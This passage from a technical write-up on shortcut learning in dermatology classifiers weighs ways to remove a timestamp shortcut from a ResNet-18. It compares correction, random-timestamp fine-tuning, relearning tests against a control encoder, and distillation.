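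The comparison favours FairREAD because it receives each patient's recorded attributes as an extra input. The researchers had also enlarged the differences in disease rates between groups, which made those attributes more useful. They judged whether the attributes had been removed from the representations by looking at two-dimensional plots, so a probe might still find them. A timestamp has no medical information to add back, so the main harm from removing its encoding is damage to whatever else is encoded along the same direction.

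### Two choices for the timestamp classifier

Suppose a developer plans to sell a frozen skin classifier that uses timestamps. Nobody will train a new head on it, so the developer can ignore residual encoding and compare only the correction's effects on accuracy. With RR-ClArC, the ResNet-18 from the original timestamp experiment gained 19 points on images with timestamps and lost 8 on images without them. If p is the share of photographs with a timestamp, and timestamps no longer depend on the diagnosis, the correction raises average accuracy when 19p > 8(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 30%.

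Applying the correction only to photographs with a timestamp would avoid the 8-point loss, but the timestamp could still change the diagnosis, because the same lesion would go through a different model depending on whether it had one. It is probably better to start by pasting timestamps at random onto photographs of every diagnosis and fine-tuning on them, as exact purification did for backdoors. The developer can then check that adding a timestamp hardly changes the scores, even in larger type or a different corner. If the model passes and keeps its accuracy, deleting the remaining encoding would prevent no errors and could lower accuracy.

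If the developer instead publishes the encoder for others to fine-tune, the same correction is a sensible start, but testing the old head is no longer enough. The developer should train a comparable network from scratch on randomly timestamped images as a control. The developer then gives both encoders new heads, and full fine-tuning, on small datasets where timestamps predict a new label such as biopsy.

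Suppose the corrected encoder starts to rely on timestamps after 20 biopsied lesions with a timestamp, and the control after 25. Most of the risk then comes from the new data, so even perfect deletion of the old shortcut's traces would help users little, and a warning about timestamps and a set of paired test images would help them more. If the control needs 500 such lesions, the corrected encoder has kept something that makes the shortcut much easier to relearn. Distilling the encoder into a fresh or partly randomised network, with random timestamps on the images used for copying, might then be worth the compute. The developer would have to repeat the relearning test on the copy and check that it still recognises lesions as well as the original.
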